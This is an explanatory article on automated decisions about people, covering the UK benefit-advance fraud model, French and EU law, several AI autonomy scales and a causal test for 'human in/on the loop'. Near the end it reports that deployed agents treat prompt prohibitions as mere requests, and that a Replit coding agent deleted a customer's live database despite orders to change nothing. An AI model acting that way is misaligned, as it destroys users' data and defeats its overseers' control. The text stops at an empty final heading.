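# Levels of AI decision-making autonomy and limits on fully automated decisions about people

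## Background: how decisions about people come to be automated

Automated decision-making is the use of computer systems to make decisions about people with little or no human consideration of the individual case. Landlords, employers, courts, insurers, police forces and social media platforms use it, according to *Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026), an overview from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group. These decisions may refuse a loan, stop a benefit, reject a job application or suspend a worker. Since the late 1970s, a growing number of legislatures have restricted such decisions when no person has taken a real part in them.

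### From a claim to a payment

Universal Credit is the United Kingdom's main benefit for people of working age who are out of work or on low incomes. New claimants who cannot cover their bills until the first payment arrives can ask for an advance of up to the estimated amount of that payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) granted 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in the year to March 2025, and estimates that fraud and error accounted for between £0 and £60 million of this. DWP uses a machine-learning model to find the fraud. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a DWP transparency record from December 2025, outlines the model.

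When a claimant asks for an advance, the Universal Credit system passes details of the claim to the model in real time. The model, which DWP trained on the outcomes of past advances, estimates the probability of fraud. Requests that score above a threshold are labelled high risk and go to DWP staff, as the legal magazine Counsel explains.

A DWP employee then reviews the available information on each flagged request and approves or declines it. The employee sees no risk score and is not told that the model flagged the request. DWP also mixes in requests from a control group to limit bias in the review. DWP typically pays an approved advance the day after the request. A claimant whose request is declined can appeal or apply again, and their Universal Credit claim continues separately.

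When no fraud control flags a request, DWP typically pays it the same day, according to *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), its July 2025 fairness assessment of the model. DWP states that a human makes all payment decisions, yet it compares the flagged requests with others that are "approved automatically". Most likely, a person decides every flagged case, including every refusal that follows from a flag, while unflagged requests go through without anyone considering them. If so, the automation favours the claimant, because an official must still make any adverse decision, meaning one that refuses, removes or reduces something the person wants or has. Officials refused around 7,000 requests after a flag over three years, which directly saved less than £5 million, DWP told a parliamentary committee.

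People can be involved at several points in this chain. Before anyone applies, someone chooses the training data and sets the threshold, which affects how every claimant is treated. An official may review a case before the outcome, a supervisor may monitor payments as they go out, and a tribunal may hear an appeal weeks later. Only review before the outcome can prevent a wrong refusal.

Engineers and lawyers describe some of these positions with the image of a loop. When a human is in the loop, a person must make or approve each decision before it takes effect, as with the flagged advances. When a human is on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or change what it does, like a supervisor who can halt a batch of automatic payments. When the human is out of the loop, the system's decision takes effect without anyone reviewing it or being in a position to stop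 it. An unflagged advance seems to come close to this, although DWP does send staff a random sample of the requests that the model rated low risk. Usage varies, and Counsel applies "human-in-the-loop" to any system that takes some input from a person, which is a much weaker condition.

### Predictions, decisions and errors

The phrase "the algorithm's decision" often conflates several steps. A prediction is an estimate, such as an 80 per cent chance that a request is fraudulent. A recommendation proposes a response, such as declining the request or asking for more evidence. A decision commits the organisation to an outcome, and execution carries it out, by releasing the money or sending the refusal letter. The advances model makes predictions, and the flag amounts to a recommendation to look more closely, not to refuse.

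The line between advice and decision is less clear than these definitions suggest. In *Minding the machine*, the legal scholar Bygrave (2000) argued that a decision must have some binding effect on its maker, who is then likely to act on it, and that calling something "advice" does not prevent it from being a decision. If staff declined every request that the model flagged, the flag would in effect be the decision, even if a person signed the letter. Outsiders may struggle to tell whether a model is advising or deciding. In *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm*, the campaign group Foxglove described a three-year investigation that began as preparation for a legal challenge to a DWP algorithm. It learned that a caseworker reviews every case without seeing the risk score, and it could not prove that the algorithm decided anything about a claim.

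A model can flag an honest request (a false positive) or let a fraudulent one through (a false negative). Lowering the threshold for flagging catches more fraud but also delays more honest claimants, so whoever sets it has to choose how much of one error to accept to reduce the other. These errors are hard to measure because DWP counts a flag as correct when an official later refuses the advance, and the official may be wrong. By this measure, the model was 2.9 times as effective at finding fraud as a control sample.

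DWP found that the model flagged non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, while officials refused about the same share of flagged requests in both groups. So false positives sent honest non-UK nationals to review more than twice as often as honest UK nationals. The review typically delayed them by a day. DWP gave the short delay as one reason it had minimal concern about unfair treatment, but it also undertook to retrain the model to reduce the disparities.

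### Rules, scores and language models

The advances model is one kind of software that makes or prepares decisions about people. An older kind follows fixed rules written by a programmer. A payroll program, for example, multiplies hours by a rate and subtracts tax. Anyone who has the rules and the data can check the result by hand. France's Commission informatique et libertés (1975), an official inquiry into computing and civil liberties, thought that payroll processing posed little threat to liberty because it applies precise general rules to objective data and leaves almost nothing to interpret. The inquiry added that automation is fully effective and just only if the program and its variants can handle every case that comes up, a condition that still holds for rule-based systems.

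In statistical scoring, developers supply many past cases with known outcomes, and the software derives from them a formula that ranks new cases by their resemblance to the old ones. The result is a probability, so some people will score badly because they resemble others who did something wrong. This is a form of profiling, the automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Bygrave divides profiling into two steps: generating a profile by looking for patterns in data, and applying it to someone. In the case of advances, DWP generates the profile when it trains the model on past fraud and applies it when the model scores a new claimant.

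Language-model agents are the newest kind of automated decision system. A language model produces text in reply to instructions, using patterns learned from very large amounts of writing. It becomes an agent when its operator connects it to tools, so that it can search a file, query a database, send a message or enter a payment, and choose each step based on the last. An agent handling a request for an advance could read the claimant's explanation, ask for a missing bank statement, then draft a refusal with reasons and send it. A scoring model produces only a number for staff or other software to act on, whereas an agent can go from prediction to execution in a single run. How far it goes depends largely on the permissions its operator grants. An agent can also write reasons that read like an official's, so a decision letter alone may not show whether a person considered the case.

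How much this matters depends on discretion, the freedom a rule leaves a decision-maker to choose between outcomes in each case. A payroll clerk has almost none, while an official who must judge whether a claimant's story is credible has a good deal. The French inquiry made roughly this distinction. It concluded that people could use computers to inform and prepare a decision but should exercise their own judgement before taking it, unless the decision had to be automatic anyway.

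### The restriction from 1978 to 2018

The French inquiry grew out of a scandal over a government project called SAFARI, which would have used a single identifier for each person across all public files. Vitalis recounts in *Informatique et liberté* that *Le Monde* ran a headline in March 1974 linking the project's name to a hunt for the French. The prime minister stopped government departments from linking further files without permission and called for a commission to propose safeguards.

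The commission reported in June 1975 that it had found few actual infringements of liberty, but it worried about the future. Computers had a reputation for never being wrong, and Commission informatique et libertés expected their users to invoke it even when the data were false or the reasoning was slanted. It thought that leaving the assessment of human situations entirely to a computer would be an abdication. It also foresaw a shift of power inside organisations. An official who cannot analyse a complex model has only common sense to set against it, so the specialists who build the model may play a major part in the decision.

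The government's 1976 bill covered courts and public administration, and Parliament extended it to private organisations. For decisions that involve an assessment of human behaviour, Article 2 of the Act of 6 January 1978 barred courts from relying even partly on automated processing that defined a person's profile or personality, and barred public bodies and private organisations from relying solely on it. *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* (Djeffal, 2020) traces the legislators' thinking through a 1977 parliamentary report. They had looked at "crime coefficients" in the United States and feared that decisions would lose their humane character and that officials would defer to computers to escape responsibility, though they accepted that human decisions are fallible too. Djeffal observes that they were legislating more for a distant scenario than for any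 system then in use.

Bygrave counts less than a handful of countries with a similar rule before the European Union adopted its Data Protection Directive in October 1995. The European Commission's first draft, in 1990, stayed close to the French wording, and later drafts added exceptions. Article 15 of the final directive required every member state to grant people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The right applied when a decision had legal or other significant effects and was based solely on automated processing intended to evaluate personal aspects, such as performance at work, creditworthiness, reliability or conduct.

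The Commission wanted people to be able to take part in decisions that are important to them. An institution that decided solely on someone's "data shadow", the picture of that person in its records, would leave them no way to influence the result. The Commission was also concerned that a human decision-maker may give a computer's output too much weight and abdicate responsibility, because the output has "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character".

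A ban on solely automated decisions helps claimants whose cases no person would otherwise hear, but it does much less about officials who defer to the machine, unless the law also covers how they reach their decisions. Researchers now call this deference automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Keeping the risk score from staff, as DWP does, is one way to reduce this bias.

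The same difficulty came up when the EU replaced the directive with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). In 2014 the European Parliament proposed that profiling with legal or significant effects should not rest "solely or predominantly" on automated processing, and should include human assessment and an explanation. That wording would have come closer to covering the deferential official. The final text, Article 22, kept only "solely", and Djeffal describes it as a compromise. Article 22 is broader than the directive in one respect, because the processing no longer has to evaluate personal aspects. It also permits solely automated decisions under certain exceptions. The GDPR has applied since 25 May 2018 (Rijo 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*).

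These laws concern what an organisation may leave to a machine, which is a separate matter from how much a particular machine does alone. The advances model shows the difference. DWP could technically start declining every flagged request automatically. The model, its data and its scores would stay the same, but the system as a whole would be more autonomous because no person would be involved between the score and the refusal. Engineers and regulators have built scales to describe how autonomous a whole system is, which is a question of fact. How much autonomy to allow is a question for law and ethics, and the answer may well differ between a decision that delays a payment by a day and one that leaves a claimant without money for rent.

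## Scales that rank systems by how much they decide alone

An autonomy level is a rank on a scale of how much a system decides or does without a person. Engineers have published such scales since the 1970s, first for remote-controlled machines, later for cars and now for AI agents. Most run from no automation to full automation, but they measure different things, so a system near the top of one scale can rank near the bottom of another.

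### Ten levels from undersea vehicles

The oldest scale still in wide use comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which reviewed how a human operator and a computer could share control of an undersea vehicle's mechanical arms and sensors, and listed ten ways of dividing the work. In the wording that later became standard, the computer gives no help at level 1. It offers a complete set of options at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3 and suggests a single one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. From level 7 up, it acts without waiting for approval or a veto. At level 7 it always informs the person afterwards, at level 8 only if asked, and at level 9 only if its program determines that it should. At level 10 it decides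 everything and ignores the person.

The list ranks systems by several different things at once. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how much choice the computer leaves open. If the person does nothing, the computer takes no action at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person learns afterward. A loan applicant whom a bank turns down gets the same letter at level 7 as at level 9, but a bank employee is more likely to notice a mistake at level 7.

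Another weakness of the list is that it mostly describes the moment of choice, although a computer can also do much of the work before and after. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) addressed this by dividing the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing a decision or action, and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, so a system gets four ratings. For a flagged Universal Credit advance, for example, gathering and analysis are automatic but the choice is not.

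They also warned that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity" and can create new work coordinating people and machines. An official who sees only the requests a model flags has a different job from one who sees every request, even if both have full authority to decide.

### Driving levels and general AI scales

The best-known scale is for cars, and the international standards body ISO (2021) published it jointly with the engineering association SAE International. Its six levels are no driving automation (0), driver assistance (1), partial driving automation (2), conditional driving automation (3), high driving automation (4) and full driving automation (5). At level 3, a driver must be ready to take over. At level 4, the car drives itself without relying on a driver, but only in certain conditions, and at level 5 it can do so wherever a human driver could.

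Later scales borrowed the short numbered ladder and the endpoint of "full" automation from the driving levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting an organisation's own AI agents into risk tiers, cites those levels as proof that a scale can serve as a basis for both regulation and industry practice. Decisions about people differ from driving, however, because a driver who supervises a car usually sits in it and shares the danger, while a recruiter who supervises a screening tool loses little when it wrongly rejects someone.

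ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), the international standard on AI terminology, has a table that resembles the driving scale. The table runs from 0 (no automation) through 1 (assistance), 2 (partial automation), 3 (conditional automation) and 4 (high automation) to 5 (full automation), at which a system performs its entire mission without outside intervention. A seventh row, 6 (autonomy), covers systems that can change their own goals or intended domain of use without outside intervention, control or oversight. A tool that rejects every applicant by itself is therefore fully automated but not autonomous, because its owner still sets its purpose.

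The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, built a scale for policymakers. The OECD's *Framework for the Classification of AI Systems* (2022) defines four levels of "action autonomy", which it traces to aviation research from 1987:

- No-action autonomy: the system cannot act on its output, and a person uses or disregards it at will.
- Low-action autonomy, or human in the loop: the system acts if a person agrees.
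- Medium-action autonomy, or human on the loop: the system acts unless a person vetoes.
- High-action autonomy, or human out of the loop: the system acts without human involvement.

These are roughly levels 4, 5, 6 and 7 or above on Sheridan and Verplank's list. The OECD's version is easier to remember, and it focuses on whether anyone has to agree before the system acts, which is the difference that matters most to the person affected.

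People still find the scale hard to apply. In June 2021 the OECD asked volunteers to classify one of seven systems with a draft of the framework, and 151 of them finished. The question on autonomy had three possible answers, and on average only 56 per cent of those rating the same system agreed. Agreement was high for AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go, but no more than half of the 26 people who rated a credit-scoring system gave the same answer. Many respondents probably knew little about how the systems worked in practice, so the survey is a better guide to how outsiders use the scale than to how a bank's own engineers would use it.

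But the OECD rated the same example, credit scoring, at two different levels. Its report gives it "Low autonomy", while the slides from the framework's launch, the OECD's *Enabling effective AI policies* (2022), give it "Medium (human on-the-loop)". At the low level, a bank employee has to agree to each refusal of an applicant, while at the medium level the refusal goes out unless the employee intervenes. The report also describes the score as a recommendation, which taken literally might mean no-action autonomy. The ratings most likely differ because banks use credit scoring in different ways, and a model's autonomy level depends on what is done with its output.

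### The user's role with an AI agent

These scales are harder to apply to AI agents because an agent takes many steps in a single task, and a person may be involved in only some of them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) therefore ranks an agent by the role its user plays over the whole task. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. It illustrates the levels with an agent and its user working on a research report about generative AI in the United States, keeping the model, tools and request the same and varying only how the two work together.

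At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the work while the agent helps on demand by suggesting search terms, summarising a document or completing a line of code. At level 2 the user is a collaborator. The user and the agent plan together and divide the tasks, and the user can edit the agent's work or take it over at any point. At level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent leads and asks the user for expertise and preferences. The user can pause the agent or request changes, but may not be able to take direct control.

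At level 4 the user is an approver. The agent consults the user only when it gets stuck, needs something like a password, or is about to take a consequential action. A level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from the final report, whereas a level 4 agent picks a format and asks the user to approve it. At level 5 the user is an observer, who can read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch but cannot otherwise influence the work.

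The role names can confuse anyone who also reads the scale that Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, sets out both scales. Morris and colleagues name the AI's role, which is consultant at level 2 and collaborator at level 3. Feng and colleagues use the same two words in the opposite order because they name the user's role. Both orders make sense, since a consultant has less control than the person who consults them. But a buyer can't tell from the phrase "consultant level" alone whether the AI or the user is in charge.

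The two schemes also differ on where autonomy comes from. Morris and colleagues expect higher levels to become possible as AI grows more capable. Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before each action, or let a weak one run alone on a simple, well-defined task. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends on the tools an agent has. A program that does calculations in the background all day and can do nothing else has high autonomy and low agency.

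Their claim seems right about permissions, as DWP's advances model showed, but capability and autonomy may not stay separate once people start using an agent. As an agent gets better at a task, its users have less reason to check it, and they may approve whatever it proposes. Feng and colleagues list this "rubber stamping" as an open question for level 4, where a person can approve everything without considering it.

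### Certifying an agent's level

Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates so that outsiders can learn what level of autonomy a developer has chosen for an agent. A certificate would be a digital document that sets the highest level at which the agent may operate, given its particular model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. A government institute, a non-profit or a company would then run private tests and either issue the certificate or return the case for revision. A new tool or setting could invalidate the certificate because an agent that gains access to a database, for example, may face new kinds of decisions.

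In these tests, evaluators would add help until the agent reaches a chosen pass mark. They first give the agent a set of tasks to do without help. If it passes, it ranks at level 5. If it fails, they try again with a user who can approve or reject actions, then with one who can also give advice, and so on. The agent's level corresponds to the least help it needs to pass.

This procedure fits poorly with the idea that autonomy and capability are separate, because how much help an agent needs depends on how good it is and how hard the tasks are. A bad recruitment agent would fail when left alone and could be given a low autonomy level, even though in real use it rejects people without asking anyone and nobody checks its work. For decisions about people, a certifier would do better to examine the agent's access rights and logs to see what it can do without permission.

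*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* nonetheless adopts the five levels unchanged as its measure of autonomy and requires stricter controls at higher levels. Other researchers are still writing new scales. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) defines five levels, AL0 to AL4, based on how people and AI divide four kinds of authority, and matches each level to a range on Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 list. Both are voluntary proposals for organisations and have no legal force.

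### Whether risk rises with each level

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Hugging Face argue for a limit using a five-level scale, which ranks systems by how much of a program's path the model controls. At the lowest level, a "simple processor", the program prints what the model produces. In a "router", the model's output determines which of two paths the program follows. In a "tool call", the model picks a function and its inputs. In a "multi-step agent", the model also controls whether to continue and what to do next. At the highest level, a "fully autonomous agent" writes new code and runs it.

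They then considered how greater autonomy affects fourteen values, including accuracy, privacy, safety and equity. They argued that an inaccurate model that only prints text produces a wrong sentence, while one that chooses tools may choose the wrong tool, and its errors compound over many steps. Privacy and security risks grow as users hand over more access. So do some benefits, including assistance, efficiency and the relevance of results. They still found "no clear benefit" of full autonomy and many foreseeable harms, and they recommended semi-autonomous systems that leave people some control.

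Mitchell and colleagues make a stronger case against the top level than for their claim that every step up adds risk. At the four lower levels, developers control which code the agent can run, so they can block a dangerous action in advance. At the top level, the agent writes its own code and can do things its developers never thought to block. This difference in kind would justify a firm limit. For the lower levels, Mitchell and colleagues rely on earlier research, product marketing, industry surveys and news reports, and they did not compare error or accident rates between levels. They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the mistake by checking other warning systems. The episode is a good argument for human checks before an irreversible act, but it has little bearing on whether a tool call is riskier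 than a router.

Mitchell and colleagues summarise the case for full autonomy. Its supporters think it could help scientists understand human intelligence and could compensate for human error and irrationality. Some also argue that artificial general intelligence would have to be fully autonomous and could help with problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control over any such system. This does not quite answer the point about human error, because a person who makes worse decisions than the machine may also make worse interventions.

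Feng and colleagues accept that the risks of a level 5 agent may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but they see two possible exceptions. The first is tasks so complex that a user's intervention would make the result worse. The second is closed environments, such as simulations, where mistakes cannot affect the outside world. The second exception does not apply to a benefits office or an employer, whose decisions always affect someone. The first might apply in a given case, depending on evidence about how well people and machines perform, alone and together.

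Feng and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that risk rises in step with autonomy. Suppose a level 5 agent can earn money by itself, while a level 4 agent can do so only after its user clicks to approve. Someone who tests each agent without a user will find the level 5 agent more dangerous, but if users readily approve, the risks are similar in practice. They apply this criticism to the safety policies of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which at the time treated an AI's ability to finish certain tasks alone as a risk threshold.

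Some of the disagreement is about words. Feng and colleagues place Devin, a commercial coding agent, at level 4 because it asks for approval. Mitchell and colleagues might put it at the top of their scale because it writes and runs code, depending on how tightly its operator confines that code. *Defining AI Agents* reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, while Feng and colleagues list two at level 5: Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, and The AI Scientist, which carries out machine-learning research and writes it up. A law that banned "fully autonomous" systems without defining the term would leave the status of all three systems open to dispute.

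### One hiring tool on six scales

A hypothetical recruitment tool shows how the scales differ. Suppose 400 people apply for a job, and a language model scores each application against the job description. The software shortlists the 20 highest scorers, and a recruiter reads their applications and decides whom to invite for interview. The software also queues rejection emails for the other 380 and sends them after 24 hours unless the recruiter steps in. The driving scale doesn't cover such a tool, but the other scales would rank it roughly as follows.

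| Scale | What it measures | The 380 rejections | The shortlist of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | How person and computer share a decision (1 to 10) | 6: acts unless the recruiter vetoes in time | 3: narrows the options to a few |
| Parasuraman and colleagues | Automation of four functions, each from low to high | Gathering, analysing and acting: high. Choosing: fairly high | Gathering and analysing: high. Choosing: fairly low. Acting: low |
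| ISO/IEC 22989 | How much of its mission a system performs without intervention (0 to 6) | 3 or 4: conditional or high automation | 1: assistance |
| OECD | Whether a system acts on its own output (four levels) | Medium: human on the loop | No-action autonomy |
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role (1 to 5) | Between 4 and 5: the recruiter can stop a rejection, but the tool never asks | About 1: operator |
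| Mitchell and colleagues | The model's control over the program's path (five levels) | Second of five: router | Second of five: router |

Some of these ranks are debatable. The standard's "mission", for instance, could mean thinning out the applications, nearly all of which the tool does, or filling the job, of which it does only a small part. The gap between the last two rows is harder to dispute. For the 380 rejections, the tool ranks near the top of Feng and colleagues' scale because it hardly involves its user. It ranks near the bottom of Mitchell and colleagues' scale because a programmer wrote both paths it can take, and the model's score only determines which one each applicant follows.

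The order would be reversed for an agent that looks through an applicant's published work, thinks up follow-up questions, sends them, and carries on until it has enough for a report. A recruiter then reads the report and the application and makes every decision. Mitchell and colleagues would call this a multi-step agent, their second-highest level. On the OECD's scale, its hiring recommendation has no-action autonomy. The agent is less predictable than the screening tool and may well leak personal data or annoy applicants with odd questions, but it cannot reject anyone.

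An employer or regulator has to know which danger it wants to rank before choosing a scale. Mitchell and colleagues' scale suits the danger that software will do something its makers did not foresee. Scales based on a person's say in the outcome better suit the danger that an organisation will refuse someone without considering their case, which is the concern of most laws on automated decisions. The range of tasks a system performs is a poor guide to either danger. One scale in *Defining AI Agents* gives its lowest rank, "restricted autonomy", to systems that conduct a single automated task, which would include a system that only rejects job applicants.

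### What a single number hides

The table needs two columns because the tool does not have one level. If the employer had to report a single rank, it could choose the low one and truthfully say that a recruiter decides who gets an interview. That rank would leave out the 380 people whose applications nobody opened. It also wouldn't show how much of the shortlist decision the tool had already made. The recruiter can choose freely among the 20 but knows them only through the model's selection and ranking. Rating the four functions separately would show this, which is the main advantage of the version by Parasuraman and colleagues.

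A rank also describes how a system was designed, which may differ from how people use it. If the recruiter spent one minute on each of the 380 queued rejections, the review would take more than six hours. If the recruiter never opened the queue, the tool would still rank as human on the loop. Distinguishing these cases requires testing whether the person could and did change the outcome, rather than adding levels to the scale.

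In 2012 the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, urged the Department of Defense (DoD) to give up levels of autonomy entirely. The Board had reviewed many DoD-funded studies on the levels, and it concluded in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* that they were of little help to designers and in some respects counter-productive. The levels drew attention to the computer and away from its collaboration with the operator. They also implied that a drone could stay at one level for an entire mission. But a drone can be at several levels at once, since it may navigate by itself while a person controls its sensors, and the division of labour may change from one phase to the next.

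The Board traced much of the trouble to a misreading of Sheridan. In its view, Sheridan's levels gave engineers a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine were interacting at a given moment. The armed services had treated them as a roadmap, in which each level was a harder engineering goal than the last and higher was better. The Board said this led to brittle equipment that needed extra staff to fill the gaps. It observed that 170 people might be supporting a single combat air patrol by "unmanned" aircraft.

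Instead of levels, the Board wanted designers to state which functions they assign to the person and which to the computer in each phase of a mission and for each rank of user. It also wanted them to be open about trade-offs. Automation tuned for familiar situations is more precise in them but tends to fail in unexpected ones. The hiring tool might similarly score conventional careers accurately but misjudge someone who spent ten years caring for a relative.

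The Board was writing about military vehicles and wanted the armed forces to use more autonomy, which it thought commanders feared for poor reasons. Its criticism is most convincing when levels are used as a plan for development. It is weaker when a level describes how an organisation reaches one kind of decision, which is close to what the Board thought Sheridan intended. Levels also have practical uses. The OECD hoped its framework would help governments keep registers of AI systems, and Mitchell and colleagues want agreed levels so that developers and users can understand what they are dealing with. A full allocation of functions is more informative, but few members of the public would read one. A sensible compromise would be to give each type of decision a level, list adverse decisions separately, and rank possible harm on its own scale.

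The "user" in these scales is usually not the person the decision is about, a problem that matters more in hiring or welfare than in flying a drone. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request to the agent, which in recruitment is the employer. They also allow the user to be another AI agent. A screening agent that did nothing without instructions from a second agent would therefore rank at level 1, the lowest, even if no human took part.

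Mitchell and colleagues do not clearly separate users from other affected people when they write that risks to people grow as the user gives up control. The risks often fall on someone other than the user. In one of their examples, an agent with access to a user's phone conversations publishes intimate information about people who never agreed to it. The OECD's framework does better by recording the affected people separately. For credit scoring, it lists a bank employee as the user and consumers among those affected, and notes that there is no way to opt out. But these entries do not affect the autonomy level.

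A rejected applicant would want to know whether anyone read the application, whether mistakes could be corrected, and who could still change the result. The answers could be the same for systems at very different levels. Feng and colleagues require an emergency off switch at level 5, but the employer controls it, and pressing it would stop further rejections without reopening those already sent.

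## Where one level ends and the next begins

A phrase like "a human reviews the results" could describe a person in the loop or on the loop. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose a causal test to distinguish the two, which asks what the process produces if the person contributes nothing.

### Gates and switches

Their definitions concern a person, H, and a decision process, P. A "causal chain manifestation" of P is one way the process can run from input to output. A default manifestation is one that occurs when nobody outside the process intervenes.

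- Human in the loop: H is in the loop if and only if no causal chain manifestation of P "can effectively generate a decision output" without H's contribution.
- Human on the loop: H is on the loop if and only if all default causal chain manifestations of P "effectively generate a decision output", but in at least one other manifestation H intervenes and "prevents, modifies, or overrides what would otherwise be the decision output", or P itself.

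Both definitions also require that H has the role because of this causal fact. The word "effectively" covers a decision that is complete but cannot take effect until someone endorses it.

A person in the loop must act before any decision is issued, while a person on the loop can stop or change decisions that the system issues without waiting for them. Baum and Laux call the first role "constitutive", because the person is part of what makes the decision, and the second "corrective". On Sheridan and Verplank's list, the line falls between level 5, where the person approves the decision, and level 6, where the person can veto it. This is just one more step up on the list, but Baum and Laux argue that the person's role changes in kind.

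A single case may not show which role a person had. When a supervisor on the loop reverses a refusal, the outcome depends on the supervisor as much as it would if approval were required. To tell the roles apart, we need to know what happens to a case when the supervisor does nothing.

### Vetoes, batches and samples

If a refusal takes effect unless an official objects within 24 hours, the official seems to be on the loop, because the refusal goes through when they do nothing. If the refusal instead lapses after 24 hours unless the official confirms it, the official is in the loop, even with the same screen, information and deadline. When the official is ill or overworked, unread refusals take effect under the first rule, while under the second they lapse and the undecided cases pile up. The second outcome is better for someone about to lose a benefit, but not much better for someone waiting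 for a first payment.

The test is less satisfactory on who may object. Suppose the applicant were the only person who could stop the refusal, by complaining in time. Under the test's wording, the system would still have a human on the loop, and the employer could count applicants as the people supervising it.

If one click approves 200 refusals, the person who clicks is still in the loop, because Baum and Laux treat any compulsory sign-off as a gate, "however routine". Something similar seems to have happened at Cigna, an American health insurer. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, investigated its claims system, PXDX, in 2023. According to *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, a summary by the trade publisher Becker's, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims through the system over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that rate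 the refusals would have taken about 100 hours in total, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes each. A former Cigna doctor described submitting 50 refusals in ten seconds. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings.

If those refusals waited for a click, the doctors were in the loop only in the sense that each refusal needed their click, which had no bearing on which claims were in the batch. Because nobody considered the individual case, a refusal like this is also a fully automated decision, so having a human in the loop does not always prevent one. Baum and Laux acknowledge that a person who approves everything without judgement provides no real oversight, and the legal test of meaningful involvement exists partly for that reason.

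Their batch example is harder to classify. They count decisions "released only after batch review" as on-the-loop supervision with a delay. But if the release waits for the reviewer's approval, the reviewer is a gate under their definition. The reviewer is a switch only if the batch is released on a timer, whether or not anyone has looked at it.

When staff check only a 5 per cent sample of refusals, their level of control depends on when they check. If they must approve each sampled refusal before it goes out, they are in the loop for those cases, but nobody can stop the other 95 per cent. If they check the sample afterwards, as in a weekly audit, Baum and Laux call this asynchronous on-the-loop control. Such checks can lead to a changed setting or a retrained model, which affects later applicants, but they come too late to prevent the refusals they examine. "On the loop" therefore describes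 the process fairly but overstates the protection for any one applicant, for whom the human is out of the loop. Sampling is also poor at finding rare errors. If 5 of 1,000 refusals are wrong, a 5 per cent sample has about a 77 per cent chance of missing all five.

### Sorted cases, standing instructions and silent monitors

A system that decides easy cases and passes the rest to staff fits neither definition as a whole. The easy cases go through without staff, so staff are not in the loop, and the hard cases produce no decision until staff act, so they are not on the loop either. Baum and Laux say the classification depends on how one divides up the process. Their example is a self-driving car that needs confirmation before it changes lanes but reroutes around traffic by itself. If easy and hard cases are treated as separate processes, staff are in the loop for the hard cases and out of the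 loop for the easy ones, unless someone is monitoring the easy ones.

That seems right but incomplete, because the system also decides, alone and for everyone, which cases are easy. If it mistakes an unusual claim for a simple refusal, the claim never reaches staff. The most important question is therefore which outcomes the system may reach by itself. For Universal Credit advances, these appear to be approvals only. The reporter Maya Miller explained in an interview carried by the broadcaster OPB that Cigna's system automatically approved claims whose diagnosis and treatment matched a list, while others ended up in the batches of refusals.

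An agent acting under a standing instruction is hard to classify for another reason. A person did contribute to the decision, but long before the case arose. Suppose a delivery company tells an agent to suspend any courier whose customer rating falls below 4.2, and six months later the agent suspends someone. The suspension would not have happened without the instruction, so a literal reading might put the manager who wrote it in the loop. Baum and Laux instead call such advance limits "anticipatory" on-the-loop control. Limits qualify only if a person sets them for a live process in a particular setting and can inspect the results and revise the limits. A limit that nobody can revisit is part of the design. Baum and Laux think anticipatory control may remain workable for agents that act too fast for anyone to watch.

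This describes the manager's control over the agent well enough, but not the courier's position. Nobody looked at the courier's case or could have stopped the suspension before it took effect, so the human was out of the loop for that decision. An instruction to suspend one named courier would be different, because the manager would already have decided the case.

The manager's control may also be weaker than it looks. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 695 incidents involving deployed agents and concluded that an agent treats a prohibition in its prompt as one request among others rather than a fixed limit. In July 2025, for instance, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database despite an explicit order to change nothing. A limit that other software enforces, such as denying the agent access to the suspension function, would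 be more reliable.

A monitor who watches every decision and never intervenes is in the loop if the decisions wait for the monitor's approval. Otherwise the monitor is on the loop, and the watching did not affect the decisions. Baum and Laux think the watching may still have value, because an attentive monitor would have stopped a faulty decision. But the causal test requires only that an intervention be possible, so it assigns the same level whether the monitor studies each case or is asleep.

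They deal with this by separately defining a "human overseer" as a person who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor consciously and intervene where necessary to substantially reduce the risks. The sleeping monitor does not meet this stricter definition. The causal test is best seen as a first step, because it establishes a person's position but not whether they do anything useful in it.

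### Coding real incidents

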